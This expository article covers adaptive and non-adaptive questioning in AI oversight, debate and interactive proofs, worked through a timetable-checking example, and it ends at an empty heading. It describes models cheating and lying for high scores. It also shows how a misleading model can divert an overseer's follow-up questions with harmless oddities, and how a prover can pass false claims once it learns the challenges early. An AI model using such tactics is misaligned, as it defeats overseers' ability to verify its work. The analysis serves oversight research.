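# Adaptive and non-adaptive questioning in debate and scalable oversight

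## What it means for an overseer's questions to be adaptive

In adaptive questioning, someone checking a claim chooses each question after seeing the replies to the earlier ones. A non-adaptive checker settles the full list of questions before seeing any reply. The difference has become a topic in AI safety because people increasingly have to judge work they could not have produced themselves, and one way to judge it is to question the AI system that produced it.

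*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of a conference organizer who has a timetable from a language model, along with the model's claim that it has no conflicts. An organizer working from a fixed list writes down every requirement the claim implies before asking the model anything: each session must fit the recorded availability of its speakers and room, and each pair of sessions that share a speaker or a room must not overlap. The organizer then picks requirements at random from this list, which the model's replies cannot change, asks the model for the records relevant to each, and compares them with the originals.

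Suppose Lee appears in the timetable as both keynote speaker and panelist. The organizer asks whether Lee can attend both sessions, and the model has to show where each one appears in the timetable. If the keynote runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and the panel starts at 10:15, the claim is false, and the organizer has learned this without reading most of the timetable. The question about attending both sessions could have come from the list. But if the model had replied that Lee would join the panel late, the organizer would want to know where the records mention that arrangement. No list drawn up beforehand would include this follow-up question, because it depends on the model's reply.

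### Why the checker is the weaker party

The organizer's position is a small instance of what AI researchers call scalable oversight. The meaning of the phrase has shifted a little. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues used it for the problem of aligning a model in training with a limited amount of human attention. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues used it for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites both definitions and reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production. The overseer need not be a person. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a search for techniques by which less capable AI systems might oversee more capable ones, though nobody has verified the alignment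 of the overseeing systems.

An overseer can be weaker because checking takes too much work. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, imagine a model that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and answers yes or no for each law the company may have broken. A human expert could read the same pages, but doing so for a single training example would be impractical. In other cases the overseer lacks the facts. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, deliberately created this situation by withholding a short story from their judges, who saw only the arguments made and quotations selected by people who had read it.

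Lack of ability is the harder problem. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) point out in *AI safety via debate* that a person who could not make a simulated robot do a backflip can still tell a good backflip from a bad one. But an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to find without help. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) warn in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that people may struggle to judge AI systems efficiently once those systems match or exceed them across a wide range of tasks.

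This would matter little if the stronger party were reliable. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argued that current training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them, and that penalties sometimes teach a model to cheat more cleverly. A milder worry involves no cheating. Michael and colleagues note that when human raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, training on their ratings teaches a model to sound truthful.

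### Overseer, prover and two kinds of error

Complexity theorists have had terms for this situation since the 1980s. The overseer is the weaker party who checks answers, called the verifier in theorems and the judge in debates. The prover is the stronger party who gives the answers, and the overseer does not trust it. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, frames scalable oversight as the question of whether a trusted verifier with limited computing power can learn to solve tasks by interacting with a more powerful prover.

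Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give the standard definition of an interactive proof. In each round, the overseer sends a message and the prover replies. Each message may depend on the claim and all earlier messages, and the overseer may also toss coins. After the last round, the overseer accepts or rejects the claim based on the transcript and the coin tosses.

Two numbers describe how good such a protocol is. Completeness is the probability that the overseer accepts a true claim from an honest prover. Soundness error is the highest probability with which any prover, honest or not, can make the overseer accept a false claim. If the soundness error is δ, then for every false claim *x* and every prover strategy *P\**,

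Pr[overseer accepts *x* after questioning *P\**] ≤ δ.

Soundness error and completeness need to be considered together. An organizer who rejects every timetable has a soundness error and a completeness of zero, while one who approves every timetable has a value of one for both. Soundness doesn't depend on trusting the prover, but completeness requires a prover that is able and willing to answer well. A fairly large soundness error is often tolerable because the overseer can repeat the protocol with fresh coin tosses. If a false claim survives one run at most a third of the time, it survives ten runs with a probability of at most 1 in 59,049. The classical theory also assumes that the overseer carries out each check correctly. A tired organizer may misread a time, so Zhang and colleagues include the chance of such mistakes in their bounds on both soundness error and completeness.

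An oracle is a source of answers whose workings the protocol cannot inspect. In work on oversight, it usually stands for human judgment or an external database such as the web. The overseer can question the oracle, but replies take time or money, so a good protocol needs few of them. In the example of the company records, the oracle is the human expert.

A theorem relativizes if it holds no matter which oracle the parties consult. Two famous theorems about interactive proofs do not relativize. Their proofs express the whole computation as algebra, which nobody can do with an expert's judgment.

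### Debate and consultancy

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to help the overseer. Two models, called debaters, see the same question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a judge reads the exchange and decides who won. Each debater aims only to win. In one of the paper's examples, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only the one line of argument that two capable debaters chose to pursue, and nothing about the beaches or the weather.

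In the basic form of debate, the judge asks no questions. Each debater decides what to attack based on what the other has just said, so the debaters make the adaptive choices. The scheme relies on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Guan and colleagues object that debate assumes one truthful model, and that oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any model is truthful. Some later experiments let the judge ask questions. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges could question both debaters after every round and chose when to stop.

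In a consultancy, a single expert replaces the two debaters and argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. The judge questions the expert before deciding. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline, meant to represent a worst case of the common practice of training a model on the ratings of people who talk to it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran the same design with language models in both roles and a fixed number of rounds. Anyone who questions a chatbot before believing it is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy, and so is the conference organizer.

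Theorists compare protocols by the hardest class of questions that an overseer can settle with them. P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning time that grows only polynomially with the length of the question. NP contains those for which a computer can check a proof of "yes" in polynomial time. PSPACE contains those that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as who wins a board game of limited length under perfect play. NEXP contains those for which a proof of "yes" may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Each class contains the one before it. In an analogy that Irving and colleagues draw, a polynomial-time judge can settle questions in P when working alone, in NP after seeing one model's argument, and in PSPACE after watching a perfectly played debate. They do not expect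 trained models to reach all of PSPACE.

### Three senses of "adaptive", and a fourth

The definition of an interactive proof lets the overseer's messages depend on the prover's, lets the prover's depend on the overseer's, and has them arrive in turn. Writers use one adjective for all of this. In the case of the timetable the senses come apart:

- The question depends on earlier answers. The model replies that Lee will join the panel late, and the organizer asks to see the record of that arrangement.
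- The overseer reveals the questions one at a time. The organizer wrote both questions in advance, but the model must state when the keynote ends before it learns that a question about the panel comes next.
- The answer depends on earlier questions. The model has already put the keynote at 10:00 to 10:30, so when the question about the panel arrives it moves the panel's start from 10:15 to 10:30.

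Questioning is adaptive, strictly speaking, when the questions depend on earlier answers. The overseer must then reveal the questions one at a time, because it cannot show the prover a question that depends on a reply the prover has not yet given. An examiner who reads out a fixed list item by item also reveals questions one at a time, but those questions are not adaptive. A fixed list does not prevent history-dependent answers, which the prover shapes to fit the questions it has already seen. A model that receives the whole list at once can make all of its answers fit together. To rule out such answers, the overseer has to change the setting, either by comparing each answer with records that the model cannot alter or by putting each question to a separate copy of the model, as in cross-examination.

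| How the organizer asks | Do questions depend on answers? | Does the model see one question at a time? | Can an answer depend on other questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands over the whole list | No | No | Yes, on all of them |
| Reads the list out item by item | No | Yes | Yes, on earlier ones |
| Asks follow-ups in one conversation | Yes | Yes | Yes, on earlier ones |
| Puts each follow-up to a fresh copy | Yes | Yes, each copy sees only one | No, if the wording gives nothing away |

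The proviso about wording matters. If a fresh copy of the model is asked "Where do the records mention that Lee will join the panel late?", it can guess a good deal about the conversation it missed.

Papers differ on who is adaptive. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) means the questioner, and contrasts an adaptive interrogator with a fixed questionnaire. Guan and colleagues mean the prover, who could answer adaptively. Zhang and colleagues let the human adapt the questions, and also prove that their bound on false acceptance holds against provers who adapt their replies.

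Chen and colleagues use "adaptive" to describe the computation being checked, not the overseer's questions. In their definition, a computation makes adaptive oracle queries if some query depends on the reply to another. For example, someone drawing up a timetable does this if they ask Lee which mornings are free and then ask the venue about rooms on those mornings. The overseer can check such a task with either a fixed list of questions or follow-ups. Adaptive queries in the task can still make checking take more work. In one of the protocols that Chen and colleagues construct, the number of oracle queries the overseer needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers of dependence between the task's queries.

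### Pursuing a weak point and being led away from it

Schnell, who compares questioning an author with running a detector over a finished essay, observes that a fixed questionnaire is a special case of an adaptive one, in which the questioner ignores the replies. The best adaptive strategy is therefore at least as informative as the best fixed list, and it may be much more so. If the organizer draws questions at random from a list, most of the few questions available will go to sessions that are in order, and if the list is long, each passed check provides little evidence. With follow-ups, the organizer can pursue the one reply that sounded wrong.

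The argument has two limits. First, it concerns the best strategy, which a real organizer may not know. Second, in Schnell's comparison the way respondents reply is fixed, whereas a model with a stake in the outcome can choose its replies to suit the questioner. Suppose the model has the information that Lee is double-booked. When the organizer asks about some other session, the model can truthfully mention a small oddity in the booking of a seminar room, harmless but worth a question, and then another. An organizer who follows up on every oddity will run out of time before reaching Lee.

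When the organizer draws questions at random from a list fixed beforehand, the model's replies cannot affect which questions are asked, so the organizer can state a minimum chance of catching a conflict whatever the model does. Zhang and colleagues stress that this guarantee does not automatically cover follow-up questions. They recover a weaker guarantee by keeping a preset probability of a random check in every round and letting the remaining questions depend on the conversation.

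Some evidence suggests that being able to ask questions is poor protection against an expert who wants to mislead. In the consultancies that Michael and colleagues ran with human experts, the judges could question the consultant in every round, yet 52% of the judges' errors came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. That figure covers every way of obscuring evidence, so it does not measure how often consultants misdirected the judges' questions. In debate, an opponent who knows the material chooses which points to challenge, which helps only if the opponent can find the flaw and has a reason to expose it.

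## Reading a fixed record: what follow-up queries save

Suppose the model has already written everything down. The overseer can look up any entry, and no entry can change. Schnell's epigraph is a complaint from Plato's *Phaedrus* that a written text only repeats itself when questioned. This is an advantage for an overseer, because the choice and order of the queries cannot affect the answers.

In this setting the option of asking follow-ups can only help, since a fixed list is just an adaptive strategy that ignores the replies. Schnell makes the point precise for an interrogator who must tell whether a human or a machine is answering, when each is equally likely beforehand. A questioning strategy π produces one probability distribution over transcripts if the respondent is human (*P*<sub>H</sub>) and another if it is a machine (*P*<sub>A</sub>). The lowest error rate that anyone can reach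 by studying the transcript is

½ [1 − TV(*P*<sub>H</sub>, *P*<sub>A</sub>)].

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when no transcript could come from both. The interrogator wants the strategy that maximizes this distance.

### The most that follow-ups can save

The formula leaves open how much follow-ups can gain over a list. When every answer is a yes or a no, simple counting gives a ceiling. An adaptive checker who makes *k* queries has one first query, at most two possible second queries (one for each answer to the first), at most four possible third queries, and so on. The strategy forms a branching tree with *k* levels, which theorists call a decision tree, and the whole tree contains at most

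1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2<sup>*k*−1</sup> = 2<sup>*k*</sup> − 1

queries. A non-adaptive checker can put all of them on a list, read the answers together, and then trace the path through the tree that the adaptive checker would have taken. Since the record is the same for both, they reach the same verdict. If the adaptive checker tosses coins, it can toss them all before starting, and each outcome gives a tree of its own.

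Canonne and Gur (2017) cite this ceiling as well known in *An Adaptivity Hierarchy Theorem for Property Testing*. It is 15 for four queries, 1,023 for ten and more than a million for twenty. When each answer can take *r* values, they give a limit of *r*<sup>*k*</sup>. A reply in ordinary prose can take so many values that the limit has no practical use, so nobody could have listed in advance every follow-up about Lee and the late arrival.

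Some records come close to the ceiling. For example, the first three bits of a record might give, in binary, the number of the room where Lee will speak, and eight more bits, one per room, might show whether each room is free. An overseer who wants to know whether Lee's room is free needs four queries with follow-ups, three for the room number and one for the room. A fixed list needs all eleven bits. If the list leaves out a room, Lee may be speaking there, and the overseer won't know whether it is free. If it leaves out a bit of the room number, two rooms remain possible, and one may be free while the other is not. The decision tree has 15 positions, but the three bits of the room number fill seven of them, so the list needs only 11 bits.

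Randomness helps the non-adaptive overseer only a little. An overseer who reads the room number and four of the eight rooms, chosen at random, finds the right room half the time and, by guessing otherwise, answers correctly three times out of four. The gap in queries between adaptive and non-adaptive overseers also grows quickly with the size of the record. With a 20-bit address, which names one of 1,048,576 cells, the adaptive overseer needs 21 queries and the non-adaptive one needs 1,048,596. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses the same count of tree positions to give a lower bound on how much of a debate's transcript a judge must read.

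Follow-up questions do not always make a search faster. Suppose someone has picked one of 1,024 items, numbered 0 to 1,023, and will truthfully answer any yes-or-no question about its number. A questioner can find the item in ten questions by repeatedly asking whether the number is in the upper half of the remaining range. A fixed list of ten questions works equally well if each question asks whether a different binary digit of the number is 1. No strategy can guarantee finding the item in nine questions, because nine yes-or-no answers have only 512 combinations. Each digit halves the candidates whatever the other digits are, so earlier answers do not affect which question is worth asking next.

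The result changes if the overseer may only look up entries. Suppose a program lists 1,023 speakers in alphabetical order and the overseer wants to know whether Lee is among them. The overseer can read the middle name, then the middle name of the half where Lee would belong, and so on, and will need at most ten lookups. A fixed list of lookups must include all 1,023 entries, exactly the ceiling of 2<sup>10</sup> − 1, because Lee could be in any position it omits.

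Canonne and Gur also measure how many rounds of follow-ups a task requires. They say a checker has *k* rounds of adaptivity if it sends its queries in *k* + 1 batches and each batch may depend on the answers to earlier ones. In their example, the record consists of *n* pointers, each giving the position of another. The checker starts from a known pointer, jumps *k* times, and must determine whether the number it lands on is even. They use such chains to build, for every *k* up to *n*<sup>0.99</sup>, a task that a checker with *k* rounds can do in roughly *k* queries. With *k* − 1 rounds, any checker needs on the order of *n* queries, about as many as it would need with no follow-ups at all.

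The number of rounds matters in practice because queries within a batch can run at the same time. Canonne and Gur give the example of experiments that are cheap but take hours. Similarly, an overseer who sends questions to human experts may prefer a longer list to several days of waiting. Repeating the whole check to reduce the error adds queries but no rounds, since the repetitions can run in parallel.

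### Proofs that a verifier checks by reading three bits

With room numbers and alphabetical lists, an overseer can be certain of the answer. An overseer who tolerates some chance of error and can choose the format of the record often needs far fewer queries. A probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP, is a written proof in such a format. The verifier tosses coins, reads a few bits at positions that depend on the tosses, and accepts or rejects.

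*Query Efficient PCPs with Perfect Completeness* (Håstad and Khot, 2005) summarizes the PCP theorem. Every true claim in NP has a proof that the verifier accepts with probability 1, or close to 1. Any supposed proof of a false claim passes only with a small probability. The verifier reads a constant number of bits, however long the proof is.

With so few queries, theorists have been able to measure exactly what adaptivity is worth for verifiers that read three bits and have perfect completeness, meaning that they always accept a correct proof. Two bits are too few unless P = NP. Each outcome of the coin tosses imposes a constraint on the bits read, and Håstad (2014) notes in *On the NP-Hardness of Max-Not-2* that when each constraint involves only two bits and all the constraints can hold together, an efficient algorithm can satisfy them all.

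An earlier verifier, also due to Håstad, reads three bits from a fixed list and checks that their sum is odd or even, whichever the coin tosses require. The lecture notes *The PCP Theorem and Hardness of Approximation* give its completeness as 1 − ε and its soundness error as ½ + ε, where ε can be any small positive number. A verifier of this kind can't have completeness 1 unless P = NP. Its checks are linear equations, and Gaussian elimination finds a solution to such equations in polynomial time whenever one exists. If correct proofs passed every check, elimination could therefore determine in polynomial time whether a claim was true.

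Guruswami, Lewin and colleagues overcame this obstacle in *A tight characterization of NP with 3 query PCPs* (1998). Their verifier also makes three queries, but it chooses where to read next based on what it has already read. It accepts every correct proof, and its soundness error is again ½ + ε. If P ≠ NP, no three-query verifier for NP can have an error below ½.

Unless P equals NP, a fixed list cannot match this if the verifier must accept every correct proof. In a non-adaptive check, each outcome of the coin tosses determines which three bits the verifier reads and what constraint they must satisfy, and there are few enough outcomes to list all the constraints. The probability that a proof passes is the fraction of constraints it satisfies. Zwick found a polynomial-time algorithm that satisfies at least 5/8 of the constraints whenever all of them can be satisfied together. If a fixed-list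 verifier had perfect completeness and a soundness error below 5/8, this algorithm would find a proof that passes with probability at least 5/8 for every true claim, while no such proof would exist for a false one. The algorithm could therefore decide every problem in NP, and P would equal NP.

*Approximating Satisfiable Satisfiability Problems* had earlier used an algorithm in the same way to rule out errors below 0.514. The argument does not carry over to adaptive verifiers, because one outcome of the coin tosses may then involve more than three bits, and as many as seven in a decision tree with three levels.

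Håstad's 2014 paper showed that a fixed list can reach 5/8. Its verifier reads three bits and accepts unless exactly two of them are "true". Five of the eight possible triples pass, so a proof filled in at random would pass 5/8 of the time. Håstad proved that no proof of a false claim can pass more than 5/8 + ε of the time, where ε is arbitrarily small. Khot and Saket had previously reached 20/27, about 0.74, and O'Donnell and Wu had reached 5/8 only by assuming an unproved conjecture, which Håstad did not need. As long as P and NP differ, 5/8 is the best possible.

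The difference between ½ and 5/8 compounds over repeated checks. Ignoring ε, an overseer who wants false claims to pass less than once in 1,000 times needs 10 runs of the adaptive check, reading 30 bits in total, or 15 runs of the fixed-list check, reading 45 bits.

An overseer who can accept a tiny chance of rejecting a correct proof gains nothing from adaptivity here, because Håstad's odd-or-even check already achieves an error of ½ + ε with a fixed list. The proportional gain also shrinks as the verifier reads more bits. For every whole number *k*, Håstad and Khot constructed verifiers with perfect completeness and a soundness error of 2<sup>−*k*²</sup> + ε. The adaptive version reads 2*k* + *k*² bits and the fixed-list version reads 4*k* + *k*². For *k* = 3 that is 15 bits against 21, and for *k* = 10 it is 120 against 140. Converting the adaptive version directly into a fixed list gives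 2*k* + 2*k*² bits, or 24 for *k* = 3. In general, a fixed list that replaces 15 adaptive queries needs at most 32,767 bits.

### Testing a large graph

A PCP verifier can rely on a format designed for checking, but most records come in whatever form their makers chose. Property testing studies how much a checker can learn from a few entries of such a record. A tester must accept with probability at least 2/3 if the record has a given property, and reject with probability at least 2/3 if the record is far from having it, meaning that more than a chosen fraction ε of the record would have to change to give it the property. The tester may accept or reject records in between.

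Researchers have studied graphs most closely for this purpose. A graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges that join some pairs of them. In *Three Theorems regarding Testing Graph Properties*, Goldreich and Trevisan (2002) considered graphs stored as a matrix, where each query names two vertices and the answer is whether an edge joins them. They proved that if an adaptive tester can test a graph property with *q* queries, a non-adaptive one can do it with on the order of *q*² queries. The non-adaptive tester picks a random set of vertices and looks up every pair within it.

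This works because a graph property does not depend on how the vertices are numbered. An adaptive tester has no information about a vertex until a query involves it, so it might as well choose each new vertex at random. Since *q* queries involve at most 2*q* vertices, a tester can draw 2*q* vertices beforehand and query every pair among them, which takes fewer than 2*q*² queries. For 50 adaptive queries, that is 4,950 fixed ones, compared with a decision-tree upper bound of about 10<sup>15</sup>. Goldreich and Trevisan issued a correction to the theorem in 2005, and researchers still rely on the result. For example, *Polynomial Property Testing* (2025) uses it to justify studying only testers that sample vertices and decide from the sample.

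The results are very different for a graph stored as lists of neighbours, where each of the *n* vertices has at most *d* neighbours and a query returns, say, the second neighbour of vertex 17. Raskhodnikova and Smith (2006), in *A Note on Adaptivity in Testing Properties of Bounded Degree Graphs*, proved that a non-adaptive tester needs at least on the order of √*n*/*d* queries. This holds for every property that does not depend only on how many neighbours the vertices have. Adaptive testers can check many of these properties, such as whether the graph is connected, with a number of queries that does not grow with *n*.

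Suppose a tester must tell whether a graph with 100 million vertices, each with at most three neighbours, has no triangles (three vertices all joined to one another) or is far from having none, with ε = 0.1. If it is far from having none, at least a tenth of its vertices lie in triangles, because deleting every edge at those vertices would destroy all the triangles. An adaptive tester picks a random vertex, looks up its three neighbours, and then looks up the neighbours of each. These 12 queries reveal every triangle that contains the vertex. Doing this for 20 random vertices takes 240 queries, however large the graph, and misses the triangles with a probability of at most 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%.

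A non-adaptive tester has to name all its vertices in advance. Even if each of its 240 queries returned a vertex's full list of neighbours, it would learn about 240 scattered vertices and almost never see how they connect. Raskhodnikova and Smith bound the chance that any two of *q* such lists meet by

½ *q*(*q* − 1) × (*d*² + 1)/*n*,

which here is below 0.3%. If no two lists meet, the tester has learned only how many neighbours each vertex has. As in the example of the room number, the answer to one query contains the address for the next. A tester that reads a matrix can name any pair of vertices outright, so it has much less need of earlier answers.

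Testing for triangles requires one round of follow-ups. Canonne and Gur prove that a ring of five vertices requires two, a ring of seven requires three, and so on. With one round fewer, the tester needs on the order of √*n* queries. They also collect cases where follow-ups save less. For properties defined by linear equations, follow-ups save few queries or none. For testing whether a function depends on at most *k* of its yes-or-no inputs, follow-ups reduce the number of queries from about *k*<sup>3/2</sup> to about *k*, ignoring logarithmic factors.

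### Why the record must come before the questions

All of these results require the prover to fix the record before learning any of the queries. If the prover can fill in the bits after seeing which ones Håstad's three-bit verifier has chosen, it can always supply one of the five passing triples, and the soundness error rises from about 5/8 to 1. The triangle test also fails, however well the tester chooses its follow-ups, because a prover who makes up neighbours on request can name a new vertex each time, so that no triangle ever appears.

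The conversion from follow-ups to a fixed list also fails with a prover. It assumes that an entry stays the same whether the overseer asks for it alone or with 2<sup>*k*</sup> − 2 others, but a prover who sees the whole list can answer differently from one who sees a single path through the tree. Follow-ups can also do worse than a list, because the prover can choose answers that influence which questions come next.

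A language model answering in conversation can do all of this. If the record is short enough, an overseer can ask the model to write it all out before asking any questions. Otherwise the overseer has to make the model behave as if such a record existed, for example by giving each question to a separate copy that cannot see the other questions.

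## Questioning a prover who can change its answers: why the order of questions matters

Even without separate copies or a stored record, an overseer can often check a prover who answers live by controlling when the prover learns each question. The clearest example is the sum-check protocol (Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, 1992). The verifier's questions are random numbers that don't depend on the prover's answers, so the verifier could write them all down before the conversation starts. But a prover who sees the whole list at the start can get almost any false claim accepted.

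### Checking a sum one variable at a time

Suppose a verifier wants to know the sum of a polynomial *g* over all inputs in which every variable is 0 or 1. The sum has eight terms if there are three variables, but 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, if there are 100, which is too many for any computer to add. The prover states the sum, and the verifier wants to check it with little more work than evaluating *g* once.

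All the arithmetic takes place in a finite field. The field of 101 elements consists of the whole numbers from 0 to 100, and every result is replaced by its remainder on division by 101, so 111 counts as 10. The sum uses only inputs of 0 and 1, but the verifier can evaluate *g* at other numbers too. This lets it catch lies, because two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. Two different straight lines, for example, meet at one point at most.

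The protocol runs as follows for a polynomial with variables *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>*v*</sub>:

1. The prover states a value *H* for the sum.
2. The prover sends a polynomial *g*<sub>1</sub>(*X*) in one variable. An honest prover obtains it by leaving *x*<sub>1</sub> open as *X* and summing *g* over all 0/1 values of the other variables.
3. The verifier checks that *g*<sub>1</sub>(0) + *g*<sub>1</sub>(1) = *H* and that the degree of *g*<sub>1</sub> is no higher than it should be. It then draws a random number *r*<sub>1</sub> from the field, called a challenge, and sends it.
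4. The prover now has to defend a smaller claim: with *x*<sub>1</sub> fixed at *r*<sub>1</sub>, the sum over the remaining variables is *g*<sub>1</sub>(*r*<sub>1</sub>). It sends a polynomial *g*<sub>2</sub>(*X*) with *x*<sub>2</sub> left open, the verifier checks that *g*<sub>2</sub>(0) + *g*<sub>2</sub>(1) = *g*<sub>1</sub>(*r*<sub>1</sub>) and sends a new challenge, and they continue in this way through all the variables.
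5. After the last message the verifier draws *r*<sub>*v*</sub>, evaluates *g* itself at (*r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r*<sub>*v*</sub>), and accepts if the result equals *g*<sub>*v*</sub>(*r*<sub>*v*</sub>).

The polynomial *g* = *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>3</sub> + *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> sums to 9 over the eight binary inputs, because *x*<sub>1</sub> contributes 4, *x*<sub>2</sub> contributes 4, and the product contributes 1. If *x*<sub>1</sub> is replaced by a variable *X*, the four settings of *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>3</sub> give *X*, *X*, *X* + 1 and 2*X* + 1, so an honest prover's first message is their sum, 5*X* + 2. The verifier checks that the values of this polynomial at 0 and 1, which are 2 and 7, add up to 9. It then draws the challenge 3, where the polynomial equals 17.

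The prover now sets *x*<sub>1</sub> = 3 and leaves *x*<sub>2</sub> open. The two remaining terms are *X* + 3 and 4*X* + 3, which add up to 5*X* + 6, and the verifier confirms that 6 + 11 = 17. If the next challenge is 10, the value to defend becomes 56. The third message is 30*X* + 13, and the verifier confirms that 13 + 43 = 56. If the last challenge is 7, 30*X* + 13 gives 223, which reduces to 21. The verifier computes *g*(3, 10, 7) itself, also gets 21, and accepts.

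### What a prover gains by seeing a challenge early

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 10. It cannot send the true line, 5*X* + 2, because the values at 0 and 1 add up to 9, so it has to send a false one. It could send 6*X* + 2, whose values at 0 and 1 are 2 and 8. This line meets the true one only at *X* = 0. The verifier draws 0 with probability 1/101, and in that case the prover's remaining claim is true and it can be honest from then on. With any other challenge, the prover still has a false claim to defend.

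A lying prover that already knows the first challenge will be 3 can do much better. It looks for a line *aX* + *b* whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 10, so *a* + 2*b* = 10, and whose value at 3 is the true one, so 3*a* + *b* = 17. In the field of 101 elements, the solution is 25*X* + 43. The verifier computes 43 + 68 = 111, which equals 10 in this field, so the check passes. At 3 the line gives 118, which equals 17 in the field, so every later message can be honest.

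| | Honest prover | Liar who does not know the challenges | Liar who knows that the first challenge is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed sum | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| First message | 5*X* + 2 | 6*X* + 2 | 25*X* + 43 |
| Its value at 3 | 17 | 20 | 17 |
| Second message | 5*X* + 6 | 8*X* + 6 | 5*X* + 6 |
| Its value at 10 | 56 | 86 | 56 |
| Third message | 30*X* + 13 | 60*X* + 13 | 30*X* + 13 |
| Its value at 7 | 21 | 29 | 21 |
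| *g*(3, 10, 7) | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Verdict | accepts | rejects | accepts |

A lying prover that learns each challenge only after sending the matching line has a 1 in 101 chance of escaping detection in each round, so its chance over three rounds is at most 1 − (100/101)<sup>3</sup>, or about 2.9%. For *v* variables and a polynomial of degree at most *d* in each, the soundness error (the chance that a false claim is accepted) is at most *vd* divided by the size of the field. Practical systems use fields with at least 2<sup>128</sup> elements, so with 100 variables and degree 3 the error is below 10<sup>−36</sup>.

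If the verifier reveals all three challenges at the start, a liar almost always succeeds. The only challenge that causes the liar trouble is 51, which is one half in this field because 2 × 51 = 102 counts as 1. A line's value at one half is always half the sum of its values at 0 and 1, so a false sum forces a false value there. A liar who sees that the first challenge is 51 can correct the lie in the second or third round. The liar fails only if all three challenges are 51, which has a probability of 1 in 1,030,301.

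A prover's answer does damage when it depends on a question the prover should not have seen yet. Depending on earlier questions is harmless, and the honest prover's answers do so too, since 5*X* + 6 is the right second message only if the first challenge was 3.

The problem would disappear if the prover wrote down in advance the message it would send after every possible sequence of challenges. This record would contain one first message, 101 second messages and 10,201 third messages, or 10,303 in all. The verifier could then draw its three numbers and look up the three relevant messages in a single batch. In a live conversation, the prover writes only three of these messages, and the verifier gets the same protection by withholding each challenge until it has received the message before it.

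### How much one prover can prove

Many questions can be turned into sums of polynomials. Suppose the model in the timetable example tells the organizer that no timetable without conflicts exists. A single timetable without conflicts would refute the claim, but nobody knows a general way to prove such claims with a short written proof. The organizer can express the requirements as a logical formula whose yes-or-no variables stand for facts such as "Lee speaks at 10:00". The organizer can then turn the formula into a polynomial by replacing "*y* and *z*" with *yz*, "not *y*" with 1 − *y*, and "*y* or *z*" with *y* + *z* − *yz*. For example, "*x*<sub>1</sub> and (*x*<sub>2</sub> or not *x*<sub>3</sub>)" becomes *x*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *x*<sub>3</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>3</sub>). The sum of this polynomial over 0/1 inputs is 3, the number of ways to make the formula true.

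The model then has to use sum-check to show that the sum for the timetable formula is 0. The organizer picks a field whose size is a prime above 2<sup>*n*</sup>, where *n* is the number of variables, so that a positive count cannot wrap around to 0. With 100 variables and 1,000 logical operations, a false claim passes the check with probability below 10<sup>−24</sup>. The organizer's work grows roughly in proportion to the formula's length.

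Shamir extended the method to every problem in PSPACE, such as finding the winner of a board game of limited length. The claim that a player can force a win alternates between "there is a move" and "for every reply". A product can express "for every", but each product doubles the degree of the polynomial, and two different polynomials of high degree can agree at many points. Shamir's proof and a simpler one by Shen both keep the degree low.

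The converse is also true. A computer with polynomial memory can go through all possible conversations, choosing the prover's best reply at each point and averaging over the verifier's coin tosses, and so find the highest probability of acceptance that any prover could reach. Theorists write IP for the class of questions that a polynomial-time verifier can settle by questioning a single prover, and the two results together give

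IP = PSPACE.

A sum-check-style verifier, whose questions are random numbers, can therefore settle every problem that any conversation with a single prover can settle. Follow-up questions cannot let the verifier settle more problems, but they may reduce the work a particular check takes. The theorem covers only computations that the verifier can write as algebra, which is why it does not relativize.

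The theorem also allows the honest prover unlimited time. In the protocol above, the honest prover's work to prove that no timetable exists grows like 2<sup>*n*</sup>, which is infeasible for 100 variables. For computations that a polynomial-time machine can carry out, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum devised a protocol (GKR) in which the honest prover also runs in polynomial time. It treats the computation as a layered circuit and uses sum-check to reduce a claim about the output to a claim about the layer below, repeating this until it reaches a claim about the input, which the verifier can check itself.

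A verifier gains very little from interaction without randomness. Leshkowitz (2017), in *On Round Complexity and Randomness Complexity in Interactive Proofs*, explains that a verifier that uses no randomness can settle only problems in NP. If the prover knows the rule by which the verifier picks its questions, it can work out the whole conversation beforehand and hand it over as a written proof. In this theory, even elaborate follow-up questions therefore give such a verifier no advantage over reading and checking a document. Randomness without interaction does not help much either, since it gives only a randomized version of NP.

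### Secret questions and random questions

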